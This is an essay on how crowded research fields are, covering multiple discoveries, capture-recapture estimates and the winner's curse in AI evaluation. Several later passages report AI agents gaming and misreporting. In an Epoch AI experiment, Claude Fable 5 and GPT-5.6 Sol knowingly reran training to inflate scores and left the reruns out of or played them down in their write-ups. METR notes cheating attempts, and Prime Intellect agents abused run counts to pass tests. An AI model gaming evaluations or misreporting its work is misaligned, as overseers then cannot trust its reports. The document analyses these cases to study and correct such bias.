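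*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ways of generating product ideas. Assigning the AI different personas and constraints made its ideas more varied. Telling an agent to make its ideas increasingly bold backfired, apparently because it kept being bold in the same direction. Those ideas scored 0.575 for diversity, compared with 0.739 when a person chose the problem and the AI proposed the solution. People working without AI still produced the most varied ideas.

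AI agents look less uniform in data analysis. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the task 20 times with no memory of earlier runs. The methods of OpenAI's Codex varied about as much as those of the human teams. Anthropic's Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of 20 human teams.

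But Claude Code's extra models did not produce more varied findings. Only 23 percent of its estimates differed clearly from zero, compared with 42 percent of the human teams'. This may help when there is one true number to estimate, but a search for the best of many ideas benefits from varied results, which running more models doesn't guarantee.

Human researchers are far from independent. Rival groups often make the same discovery at about the same time. In matrix multiplication, capable people kept to the laser method for almost four decades and missed the far larger improvement that OpenAI's AI found in 2026. Their work resembled a large number of attempts (N) with a high correlation (ρ) between them.

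A research community of humans and AI could therefore explore more than either group alone, even if AI models are more alike than people are. If humans overlook a random tenth of the earlier pool of 1,000 items, and AI models independently overlook a random tenth, only about ten items escape both, and the largest of them typically has size 3 instead of 10. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because language models learned much of what they know from papers that humans wrote.

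## What do simultaneous discoveries say about how crowded a field is?

When researchers make the same discovery independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus and Darwin and Wallace with natural selection, sociologists call it a *multiple*. A discovery made by only one person or team is a *singleton*. Multiples should be more common when more researchers are searching and fewer discoveries are available, so their rate ought to indicate how crowded a field is and how much it has left to find. But the rate is hard to measure, and it depends on more than crowding.

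### Lists of multiples

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they argued that once its preconditions are in place, an invention is inevitable and doesn't depend on any one inventor. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had collected 264 cases. He proposed that every discovery could in principle be made by several people independently, so the ones made only once need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives one of his examples, Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries stayed unknown until others made them again.

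A list of discoveries made independently more than once can't show what share of all discoveries they are, because its compilers didn't count the discoveries made only once. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that we know which scientists made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed.

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price tried to supply the missing numbers from probability theory. He imagined a thousand apples on a tree and a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. Some apples attract two or three hands, and others none. If an apple attracts m hands on average, the number of hands on it approximately follows a Poisson distribution:

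$$P(k \text{ finders}) = \frac{m^k e^{-m}}{k!}$$

Price set m to 1 and compared the result with Merton's list.

| Independent finders | Merton's list | Poisson model, 1,000 discoveries, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not counted | 368 |
| 1 | not counted | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

The model matches the middle rows fairly well, and it implies that 368 discoveries had not yet been made. But that number depends heavily on m, and different parts of the list give different values of m. In a Poisson distribution the ratio of triplets to doublets is m/3, which here gives m = 0.85 and about 530 discoveries not yet made. The ratio of quadruplets to triplets is m/4, which gives m = 1.33 and about 180. The last row doesn't fit at all, probably because some discoveries attract far more searchers than others.

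The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton drew a different conclusion from the same kind of data, that each searcher's chance of success must be small even when the field as a whole is likely to succeed. If ten teams each had an even chance of making a certain discovery, five finders would be the most common outcome, and exactly two would occur only 4 percent of the time. But real lists consist mostly of doublets, discoveries with exactly two finders. Simonton's own, longer list gave an m of about 0.8.

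Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected in 1983 that finders are not independent, because news of a discovery makes other people less likely to make it again. If they are right, a list with few triplets may reflect fast communication rather than a lack of searchers. Two people may also reach an idea by different routes and describe it in different words. INSEAD Knowledge reports that social scientists have argued for decades, sometimes fiercely, about when to count such cases as the same discovery.

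### From duplicates to what is left

Suppose somebody did count the singletons. Under the Poisson model, a discovery has at least one finder with probability 1 − e^(−m) and exactly one with probability m e^(−m). Among the discoveries that people have made, the share with two or more finders is therefore

$$1 - \frac{m e^{-m}}{1 - e^{-m}}$$

while a share e^(−m) of the whole pool is still undiscovered.

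| Average finders per discovery, m | Found items with two or more finders | Pool still undiscovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 61% |
| 1 | 42% | 37% |
| 2 | 69% | 14% |
| 3 | 84% | 5% |

A field that finds most of its pool will make many of its discoveries more than once. To find 90 percent of the pool, m must be 2.3, and then 74 percent of the discoveries have more than one finder. Merton made this argument without the formula, warning that a funder who awards only one grant per problem to avoid "wasteful duplication" may get no solution at all.

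The table assumes that every discovery is equally easy to find. If that is false, the estimate of what is left can be badly wrong. If a pool of 1,000 items has 100 conspicuous ones with m = 2 and 900 obscure ones with m = 0.05, searchers will find about 130 items, 46 percent of them more than once. That leaves 87 percent of the pool, nearly all of it obscure, but applying the formula to the 46 percent would give an estimate of only a third.

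### How often do scientists get scooped?

Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, keep unusually good records. Journals require them to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it hidden for two to six months until publication. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams uploaded the same structure before any could see the others' work. These races involved 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 5 percent.

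Scientists think they are scooped much more often than they are. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely they were to be scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average answer was 27 percent, but the true figure was 3 percent.

Other fields give similarly low numbers. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several studies:

- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics by Warren Hagstrom, 63 percent said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. Only 1.2 percent said it had already happened to their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5 percent per project.
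- In evolutionary medicine, more than one paper introduced the same new technical term in the same year for 197 of 3,488 terms, or 5.6 percent. Some of those papers had the same author, so the true rate is lower.
- The American patent office decided 1,329 disputes between 1998 and 2014 over who had invented something first. That is about 0.02 percent of the applications it granted over a similar period.

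Michaël Bikard found many more examples of simultaneous discovery, but they aren't enough to calculate how often it happens. He used an algorithm to find pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite together in the same brackets, and it found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. The method only works for papers with enough citations and enough citing papers whose full text is available, and Clancy could not tell how many of the 29.3 million qualify.

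The protein data include only teams that finished within a few months of each other. Once a structure is public, most rivals stop, so nobody learns how many would have succeeded later. The 2.5 percent rate of simultaneous discovery may be low only because this window is short, so we can't use the table to conclude that 95 percent of the pool is undiscovered.

The length of that window greatly affects the estimate. Clancy treats a 2 to 3 percent risk as yearly and calculates that if a scientist drops an idea, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody else will publish it within 20 years. But the 3 percent that Hill and Stein measured covers only the time between submission and publication. If that takes four months, the yearly risk is about 9 percent, and the chance that nobody else publishes the idea within 20 years falls to 16 percent. Both calculations assume a constant risk.

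The most promising ideas are also more crowded than the average idea. Papers on proteins that several teams solved at once received an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for papers on other proteins. The most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that science has plenty of backup discoverers for ideas that look important beforehand, but few for ideas whose importance only becomes clear later. A field could therefore search many times for its obvious large discoveries while hardly anyone looks for the large ones that seem minor at first.

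### Why do proofs arrive in pairs?

Mathematicians sometimes solve a problem twice in one year after decades of failure. *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two’s?* (Lipton, 2011) presents a model by Ken Regan in which these pairs occur by luck. If a problem typically takes 25 years to solve and its chance of being solved is the same every year, the chance of a second proof within a year of the first is about 4 percent. Lipton was still puzzled, because pairs seemed more common than that among the major results he knew.

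Several readers, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, objected that a problem's difficulty doesn't stay constant, because new tools can make a hopeless problem reasonable to work on. Suppose a problem is impossible for 23 years, and then a new method leads to solutions at a constant average rate of one every two years. The first proof will also take 25 years on average, but the chance of a second proof within a year of the first is now 39 percent.

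Mathematics has many cases of simultaneous discovery. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, calls the cause an "unlocking idea". In 2013, Yitang Zhang and James Maynard made independent advances on the gaps between prime numbers, building on a breakthrough from 2005. A reader of Lipton's essay recalled that in 1984 four groups, all inspired by recent work of Vaughan Jones, announced within a few days of each other the same new way of telling knots apart. The editors published the results as one paper with six authors.

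Whitty suggests that very heavy machinery makes simultaneous discoveries less likely, since only a small group of experts can use it and they coordinate their work. A lack of simultaneous discoveries can therefore mean that few people have the tools, even if there is plenty left to discover. A cluster of them may mean that a new set of discoveries has just come within reach and everybody has started on the same ones, rather than that few are left.

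### Estimating a pool from the overlap

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The method, called *capture–recapture*, also works for discoveries if two groups search the same pool separately.

Suppose one laboratory finds 40 improvements and another finds 30, of which 12 are the same. The second laboratory has found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30 percent. If that is also its success rate for the whole pool, its 30 improvements are 30 percent of the total:

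$$\text{total} \approx \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

Together the laboratories have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 improvements, so about 42 remain. This estimate is uncertain because the overlap depends partly on luck. If the true total were 100, the laboratories would usually share between 8 and 16 improvements, which would give estimated totals from 150 down to 75.

A bigger problem is that both laboratories tend to find the easy improvements. For example, there might be 40 easy improvements, of which each laboratory finds half, and 400 hard ones, of which each finds 5 percent. Each laboratory would then have 40 improvements, and they would share about 11. The formula would give a total of 145, but the true total is 440.

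Leaks, shared methods and models with the same blind spots also make the pool look smaller than it is. If 6 of the 12 shared improvements in the first example reached the second laboratory through gossip or a new employee, that laboratory found only 24 by itself, 6 of which the first laboratory also found, and the estimated total rises from 100 to 160.

The error goes the other way when groups avoid each other's topics or lose contact. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. Citations to work from the other side fell by 85 percent, and the topics of the two sides' papers drifted apart. Because of this drift, an estimate based on overlap in 1918 would have exaggerated how much there was to find.

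The method also counts all improvements equally, regardless of size, whereas the question here is about the largest ones. One could apply it to large improvements alone. If the two laboratories had found 6 and 5 large improvements, with 4 in common, the estimated total would be 7.5, and they would already have found 7. This would be fairly good evidence that few large improvements *of the kind both laboratories look for* are left.

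### Two coincidences in 2026

Two recent cases look like strong evidence of crowding in AI-driven research. The first concerns the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an AI-generated refutation on 26 October.

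Whether this is one discovery or two depends on whether we count results or algorithms. Both laboratories showed that the hypothesis is false, but their algorithms achieve different things. Anthropic's beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10,000 variables. OpenAI's counts all the solutions instead of just deciding whether one exists. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than exhaustive search for inputs with fewer than 2^131,071 (about 10^39,000) variables and clauses.

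The second case is cryptography. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so anyone could have found them earlier. But The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the laboratories name no algorithm and will not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines, so outsiders can't tell whether the two found the same weakness. If each found two weaknesses, the overlap formula gives a total of two if they share both, four if they share one, and no upper limit if they share none.

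These cases do show that a rival could reach a major result without copying the leader, and that in October neither laboratory had a long public lead. They also fit the idea that a new tool made the results possible. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had stood for 27 years, and if the chance of a refutation were a constant 1 in 27 per year, a second would follow within a month of the first only about 0.3 percent of the time. More likely, both companies' models had recently become good enough to refute it. The announcement dates are weaker evidence than the discovery dates would be, though, because a company that expects a rival to publish has a reason to hurry.

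We can't estimate how much is left to find from two coincidences, because we noticed them for being coincidences. The formula also requires a count of all the discoveries that only one laboratory made, such as OpenAI's exponent for matrix multiplication. If each laboratory made 10 comparable discoveries and two were the same, the pool would hold about 50. If each made 100 and two were the same, it would hold about 5,000, and 96 percent of them would still be undiscovered.

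### A shorter lead on an equally large discovery

Crowding does reliably shorten the time for which a discoverer is alone. Suppose that a certain training method would double the efficiency of AI training, and that each laboratory independently finds it at a constant rate r per year. With n laboratories, the first finds it after 1/(nr) years on average. The other n − 1 are still searching, so the second follows after another 1/((n − 1)r) years. With r = 0.1:

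| Laboratories searching | Average wait for the first finder | Average lead over the second | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years | 10 years | Twofold |
| 11 | 11 months | 1 year | Twofold |
| 101 | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | Twofold |

Adding laboratories doesn't change the last column. The discovery comes sooner and spreads faster, but the world still gets a doubling all at once. Christiano's crowded field may well prevent one project from pulling far ahead of the others, but the whole field can still jump. People often conflate these two outcomes in the debate about AI takeoff.

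Being first is much of the reward for a discoverer, but Hill and Stein found that the penalty for coming second is smaller than scientists fear. Scooped teams' papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners' papers, while the biologists they surveyed expected a loss of 59 percent. The losing paper received 44 percent of the pair's citations.

Fear of losing a race still changes how scientists work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein argue that the most promising projects attract the most competitors, so scientists rush them. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that teams in the most competitive protein races uploaded their structures two months faster than teams working on less sought-after proteins, but did significantly worse work. The first published versions of the most valuable discoveries may therefore need the most checking.

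## Is the winning result as good as it looks?

The formulas so far assume that each result's quality is known exactly. In practice, the score a team measures for a new training method is the method's true quality plus an error. The error depends on things like the random numbers that started the run and the questions that happened to be in the test. A company that tests a hundred methods and picks the one with the highest score favours lucky methods as well as good ones, so the winner's true quality tends to be lower than its score. This is called the *winner's curse*.

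### Half of the best score is luck

Suppose a method's true quality Q and the error E are independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score S = Q + E then has a standard deviation of √2. The expected best of 100 standard normal draws is 2.51, so the expected best score among 100 methods is √2 × 2.51, or about 3.5.

If we know only that the winner's score is s, Q and E each contribute half of s on average, because they have the same distribution. The winner's expected true quality is therefore about 1.8.

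If true quality has mean μ and standard deviation σ_Q, and the error has mean 0 and standard deviation σ_E, then

$$E[Q \mid S = s] = \mu + r\,(s - \mu), \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Here r is the *reliability*, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. Statisticians call the step from s to this lower value *shrinkage*. The number of candidates N doesn't appear in the formula, but it raises the best score, so the overstatement grows with N:

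$$\text{expected overstatement} = \frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}} \times (\text{expected best of } N \text{ standard normal draws})$$

| Candidates | Best score | Its true quality | Overstatement | Best with perfect measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

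Testing more candidates still leads to a better choice on average, but the winner's score overstates its quality by more. Noise reduces the expected gain from selection by as much as a correlation of 1 − r between perfectly measured draws would. With r = 0.5, choosing the best of a hundred candidates from noisy tests gives about the same expected gain as choosing the best of 16 from perfect tests.

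### From oil leases to every choice

In 1971 three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, tried to explain why oil companies earned so little from drilling rights they had bought at auction in the Gulf of Mexico. Each company estimates how much oil lies under a tract, and the one with the highest estimate usually bids the most. Even if the estimates are right on average, the winner's estimate is likely to be too high. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) supported this hypothesis with a more general mathematical model.

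The engineers also studied a famous auction in Alaska. According to Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why the Winners in an Auction Often Overpay*, the winning bids totaled 900 million dollars and the second-highest bids only 370 million. The winners could have bid a third less and still won four-fifths of their leases.

No auction is necessary. In 2006 James Smith and Robert Winkler described the same effect for anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest estimate, and they called it the *optimizer's curse*. Their example has three options and errors with standard deviation 1. In Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, they reported that a programming error had made the disappointment in their original table too small. These are the corrected values:

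| Difference in true value between neighbouring options | Chance of choosing the best | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The winning option falls furthest short of its score when the options are equally good, but in that case no other choice would have been better. A badly exaggerated score therefore doesn't mean the choice was bad.

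*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, which is to start with a *prior*, a distribution of true values before any testing, and then rank the options by their expected true values given the test results. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), the prior must be the distribution that the true values really come from for this to remove the bias. Each estimate is then right on average given the test results, and choosing the highest one adds no bias because the choice depends only on those same results.

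Shrinking the score with a wrong prior leaves part of the bias in place. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5, but the company assumes 1. The best of 100 scores is then about 2.8. The company shrinks it to 1.4, but the true value is only 0.56.

A company can estimate the prior from its own tests. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.41 across methods and 1 across repeated tests of the same method, the variances are 2 and 1. The difference, 1, is the variance of true quality. This is a simple form of the hierarchical Bayesian analysis that *The optimizer's curse* (2026) credits to Smith and Winkler.

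### When error has the heavier tail

The normal distribution is only one case. For any distribution of quality, if the errors are normal with standard deviation σ and f is the density of scores, the expected error in a score of s is

$$E[\text{error} \mid S = s] = -\sigma^2\,\frac{f'(s)}{f(s)}$$

The density f is a mixture of bell curves, one centred on each possible quality q. The slope of each curve at s is its height times −(s − q)/σ², where s − q is the error. Averaging over q gives the formula. A score is therefore more exaggerated where higher scores become rare more quickly.

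For Pareto quality, the density of high scores falls approximately as s^(−alpha − 1), which gives an overstatement of about (alpha + 1)σ²/s. It shrinks as the score rises. For exponential quality with mean 1, the overstatement is about σ² at every high score. With σ = 1, the best score overstates true quality by:

| Candidates | Normal quality | Exponential quality | Pareto quality, alpha = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
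| 100 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.003 |

If quality has a much heavier tail than error, extreme scores almost entirely reflect real quality. If error has the heavier tail, testing more candidates can lead to a worse choice. For example, suppose quality is standard normal and measurement is perfect, except that one test in a thousand has a bug, such as test answers that leaked into the training data. A bug adds at least 10 to the score, and adds more than x with probability 10/x.

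| Candidates | True quality of the winner, no bugs | True quality of the winner, with bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.02 |

About ten of the 10,000 candidates have a bug, and the winner is the one whose bug inflates its score the most. Its true quality is close to that of a randomly chosen candidate.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. The paper studies reward models, programs that learn from human ratings to score an AI's answers and that developers then use to train the AI. One theorem applies when the error has a heavy tail, in a broad sense that includes the lognormal, and true usefulness has a sufficiently lighter one. As the required score rises, the expected usefulness of the answers that reach it falls back to the ordinary average. Another theorem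 applies when the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and usefulness has no upper bound. In that case, expected usefulness grows without limit as the required score rises.

Exponential errors lie between these cases. If they have mean 1 and quality is standard normal, the expected quality of high scorers levels off at 1.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models and found scores that looked mostly normal, though one plot was ambiguous. But their theorems on selecting high scores assume that error and usefulness are independent, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge seems false in practice. Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare bugs. If one answer in a million exploits a flaw, 16,000 samples will probably contain none, but an AI may still find the flaw during training.

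An AI that cheats on a test can cause errors of this kind. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Counting cheating attempts as successes instead of failures raised the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours, a larger change than ordinary noise would produce.

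### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare anonymous answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies could privately test many variants of a model there and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also submits models to Chatbot Arena.

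To measure the effect, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

Arena, the leaderboard's operator, correctly replied that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. A margin of about 21 points corresponds to a standard error of about 11, so two identical copies would differ by 12 points on average. But ordinary noise is enough to cause the winner's curse. If a company tested 27 identical copies this imprecisely and published the best score, that score would be about 20 points too high.

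Arena's own estimate of the bias is smaller, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. This implies a standard error of about 5 points per variant, so the disagreement is largely about how precisely each score is known. Arena also objected to a simulation in the study. Singh and colleagues report its result as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, which can't both be right. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note by Arena's operators, says the simulation confuses gains from real differences in quality between variants with gains from noise. Only the gains from noise are a bias, since a leaderboard is meant to help a company find its best variant.

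This is the distinction between Q and E. The 38-point difference between the two larger variants was probably partly real, since it is about 2.2 standard errors. But a variant can be truly better at winning votes without being better at anything else. Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from the Arena, and its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. Arena replied that the benchmark has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to its own leaderboard.

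### AI agents that rerun until they get lucky

AI agents have discovered the same trick. In an experiment reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The task was to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain, but its method made training much slower. After adjusting for this and leaving out improvements that broke the task's rules, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

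Fable 5 and Sol both reported more than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made their methods look better, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out entirely.

Ten reruns all have the same true quality, so the best score is typically 1.5 standard errors above it. Ordinary shrinkage doesn't correct this bias, and the right estimate is the average of all ten. A reader who sees only the best score can't correct it without knowing that there were ten runs.

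### Gains that disappear

Retesting can also expose errors that have nothing to do with luck. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) reexamined Orcetra, their own program for automatically choosing machine-learning models. It had beaten two established rivals on 57 percent of 513 datasets. But it had picked its best candidate by looking at the test data, and it had often overrun the 60-second limit, with a median of 120 seconds. When they corrected both problems on a subset of the datasets, its win rate there fell from 59 to 34 percent.

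Choosing the winner on the test data accounted for only 4.8 percentage points of this drop, and unequal computing time accounted for most of the rest. The winner's curse was about a fifth as large as a standard formula predicts, because Orcetra scored all its candidates on the same test data. If a test happens to be easy, it raises every score and hardly changes the ranking. Correlated errors like these make a search more accurate, even though correlation between the attempts themselves makes it less productive.

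Training gains can disappear at larger scale for a similar reason. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how much small language models depend on their hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. They tried random settings and counted how many came close to the best possible result. For models with 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the settings did, compared with 28.1 percent for models with 134 million.

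Suppose a researcher tries 16 random settings for a new method on the smallest models but only 4 for the old one. The new method then has a 73 percent chance of finding at least one good setting, compared with 28 percent for the old method, so it can win even if it is no better. On the larger models, the old method's chance is also 73 percent, so much of the apparent gain may disappear. Repeating the small experiment with the same settings would reproduce the false gain.

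Lourie and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about small experiments. With 256 settings at each model size, the smallest models followed a clear pattern that also held for larger ones, but no pattern was visible with 4 settings.

### Comparing the remedies

We can calculate how well different remedies work in the example of 100 methods, where quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1. The best possible choice would have an expected true quality of 2.5.

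| What the company does | Extra tests | True quality of its choice | Overstatement of the reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the best score | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Shrinks the best score | 0 | 1.8 | 0, if the prior is right |
| Retests the winner once and reports the new score | 1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Tests all 100 again and averages | 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Tests the top ten again, ten times each | 100 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

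The last row assumes that the company combines the old and new scores to choose the winner but reports only the average of the new ones. One more fresh test of the winner would remove the remaining 0.2.

Shrinkage requires no extra tests, but it can't improve the choice when all the scores are equally precise, because it leaves their order unchanged. It can improve the choice when some scores are noisier than others. If one method scores 3 with an error variance of 4, and another scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25, their estimates shrink to 0.6 and 1.6, so the second is the better choice.

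Evaluators also need to keep fresh data separate from the old. If a company tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena plans to label its score provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. If the leaderboard adds these to 3,000 old votes, an 11-point bias falls only to about 7 points. Using the new votes alone would remove the bias immediately.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveyed research papers that use predictive models to choose policies and found that most did not correct for the winner's curse. In 21 percent of the papers, researchers checked the model on separate data but then reported the model's own estimate of how well the chosen policy would work. This check is not enough, because even an accurate model can overestimate how well the policy that looked best will work.

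Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a working system of retests. The company had 18 AI models compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. To claim a record, an agent must train with its method eight times from fixed random starting points, and the average result must beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. In earlier versions, agents abused the number of runs to pass the statistical test. Fixed starting points prevent an agent from repeating the same method until it passes. However, an agent that submits a hundred slightly different borderline methods still has up to a 10 percent chance of a lucky pass.

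The more successful agents tested promising methods in stages. They ran borderline methods three times and completed all eight runs only when their estimate of the noise justified it. Several also compared methods from the same starting point, which cancels much of the noise, as Orcetra's shared test data did.

### What luck does to a history of records

Noise doesn't change how often records appear in the fresh-draw model, because scores with independent errors are still independent draws from a fixed distribution. But in the normal example with r = 0.5, the average new record raises the score by 1.4 times as much as it would with perfect measurement, while true quality rises by only 0.7 times as much. After a thousand attempts, about 42 percent of new records are actually worse than the ones they replace.

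A history of records can also have a different tail from the underlying quality. If quality is normally distributed but errors follow a power law, the largest scores will also follow a power law, and an estimate of alpha will describe the errors.

Better measurement can make a field look exhausted. Suppose researchers have made a thousand attempts with r = 0.5, and the record score is 4.58. The record holder's true quality is about 2.29. If the researchers then learn to measure perfectly, about one new attempt in 90 will be better than the record holder, but only one in 430,000 will score above 4.58. New records will almost stop, even though the quality of new ideas hasn't fallen.

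The solution is to remeasure the old record. Prime Intellect did this with its starting point, a method that a public leaderboard had accepted at 3,250 steps. Under the company's stricter test, the method needed 3,290 steps, and the agents started from that number.

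## Do real sequences of records behave like repeated draws?

In early 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent spend two days trying to improve the training of a small language model. According to Fortune (2026), it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Under the fresh-draw model, 700 attempts give about seven records on average, and the chance of 20 or more is below 1 in 100,000. Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* mentions another run that kept 29 improvements from 276 experiments, for which the fresh-draw model predicts about six.

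Some of the 20 improvements may have been lucky measurements. But together they made a larger model train 11 percent faster, so luck can't explain all of them. A likelier reason for the high count is that the agent kept each improvement and built on it, whereas in the fresh-draw model every attempt starts from scratch.

### Nine kinds of record

Yin and Wang tested the fresh-draw model on 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks. Their data include the attempts that set no record, which most histories of progress leave out. The last two columns below are calculated from their totals, assuming that all tasks in a domain are equally long.

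| Domain | Tasks | Attempts | Attempts per task | Records per task under fresh draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 | 1,169 | 8 |
| Protein structures | 3,644 | 143,343 | 39 | 4 |
| AI benchmarks | 385 | 10,439 | 27 | 4 |
| Biomedical prediction contests | 70 | 15,529 | 222 | 6 |
| Kaggle data-science contests | 2,067 | 5,792,702 | 2,802 | 9 |
| TopCoder data-science contests | 414 | 188,807 | 456 | 7 |
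| Programming contests | 19 | 45,914 | 2,417 | 8 |
| Formula 1 circuits | 41 | 589,081 | 14,368 | 10 |
| Wheel-building experiments | 56 | 1,400 | 25 | 4 |

In all nine domains, records accumulated faster than ln N but more slowly than N. Waits between records were very uneven, and most attempts fell within a few long waits. The probability of a wait of length w fell roughly as a power of w, with an exponent between 2 and 3. Repeated draws also produce very long waits, so long waits alone are not evidence against the repeated-draws model.

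The order of the waits between records is better evidence. If each attempt were a fresh draw, a long time since the last record wouldn't affect the chance of a record on the next attempt. In the data, a long time since the last record predicted a long wait for the next. The number of records also varied far more between tasks than it would if records were independent.

Differences between tasks could produce part of this. If records are frequent in one contest and rare in another, long waits will tend to follow long waits in the pooled data, even if waits within each contest are independent. But such differences wouldn't explain why there are so many records.

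### Replacing one part at a time

Yin and Wang explain the patterns with a model in which a solution has very many parts, each with a quality between 0 and 1. With some fixed probability, an innovator makes a *radical reset*, which draws a new random quality for every part. Otherwise, the innovator starts from the best existing solution, tries random replacements for one part until one is better, and then moves on to the next part.

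If the current version of a part has quality x, a replacement fails with probability x, and w replacements in a row fail with probability x^w. Since x is itself a random draw between 0 and 1, the average chance of w failures is

$$\int_0^1 x^w\,dx = \frac{1}{w+1}$$

Adding these chances over all w gives the expected wait, which is infinite. But no wait within a sequence of N attempts can be longer than N, and the sum up to N is about ln N. Improvements therefore arrive about once every ln N attempts, so that

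$$\text{number of records} \approx \frac{N}{\ln N}$$

With fresh draws, each record makes the next one harder. Here, the innovator moves after each success to a part that nobody has improved yet, where success is easy again. A thousand attempts produce around 150 records, compared with 7.5 for fresh draws.

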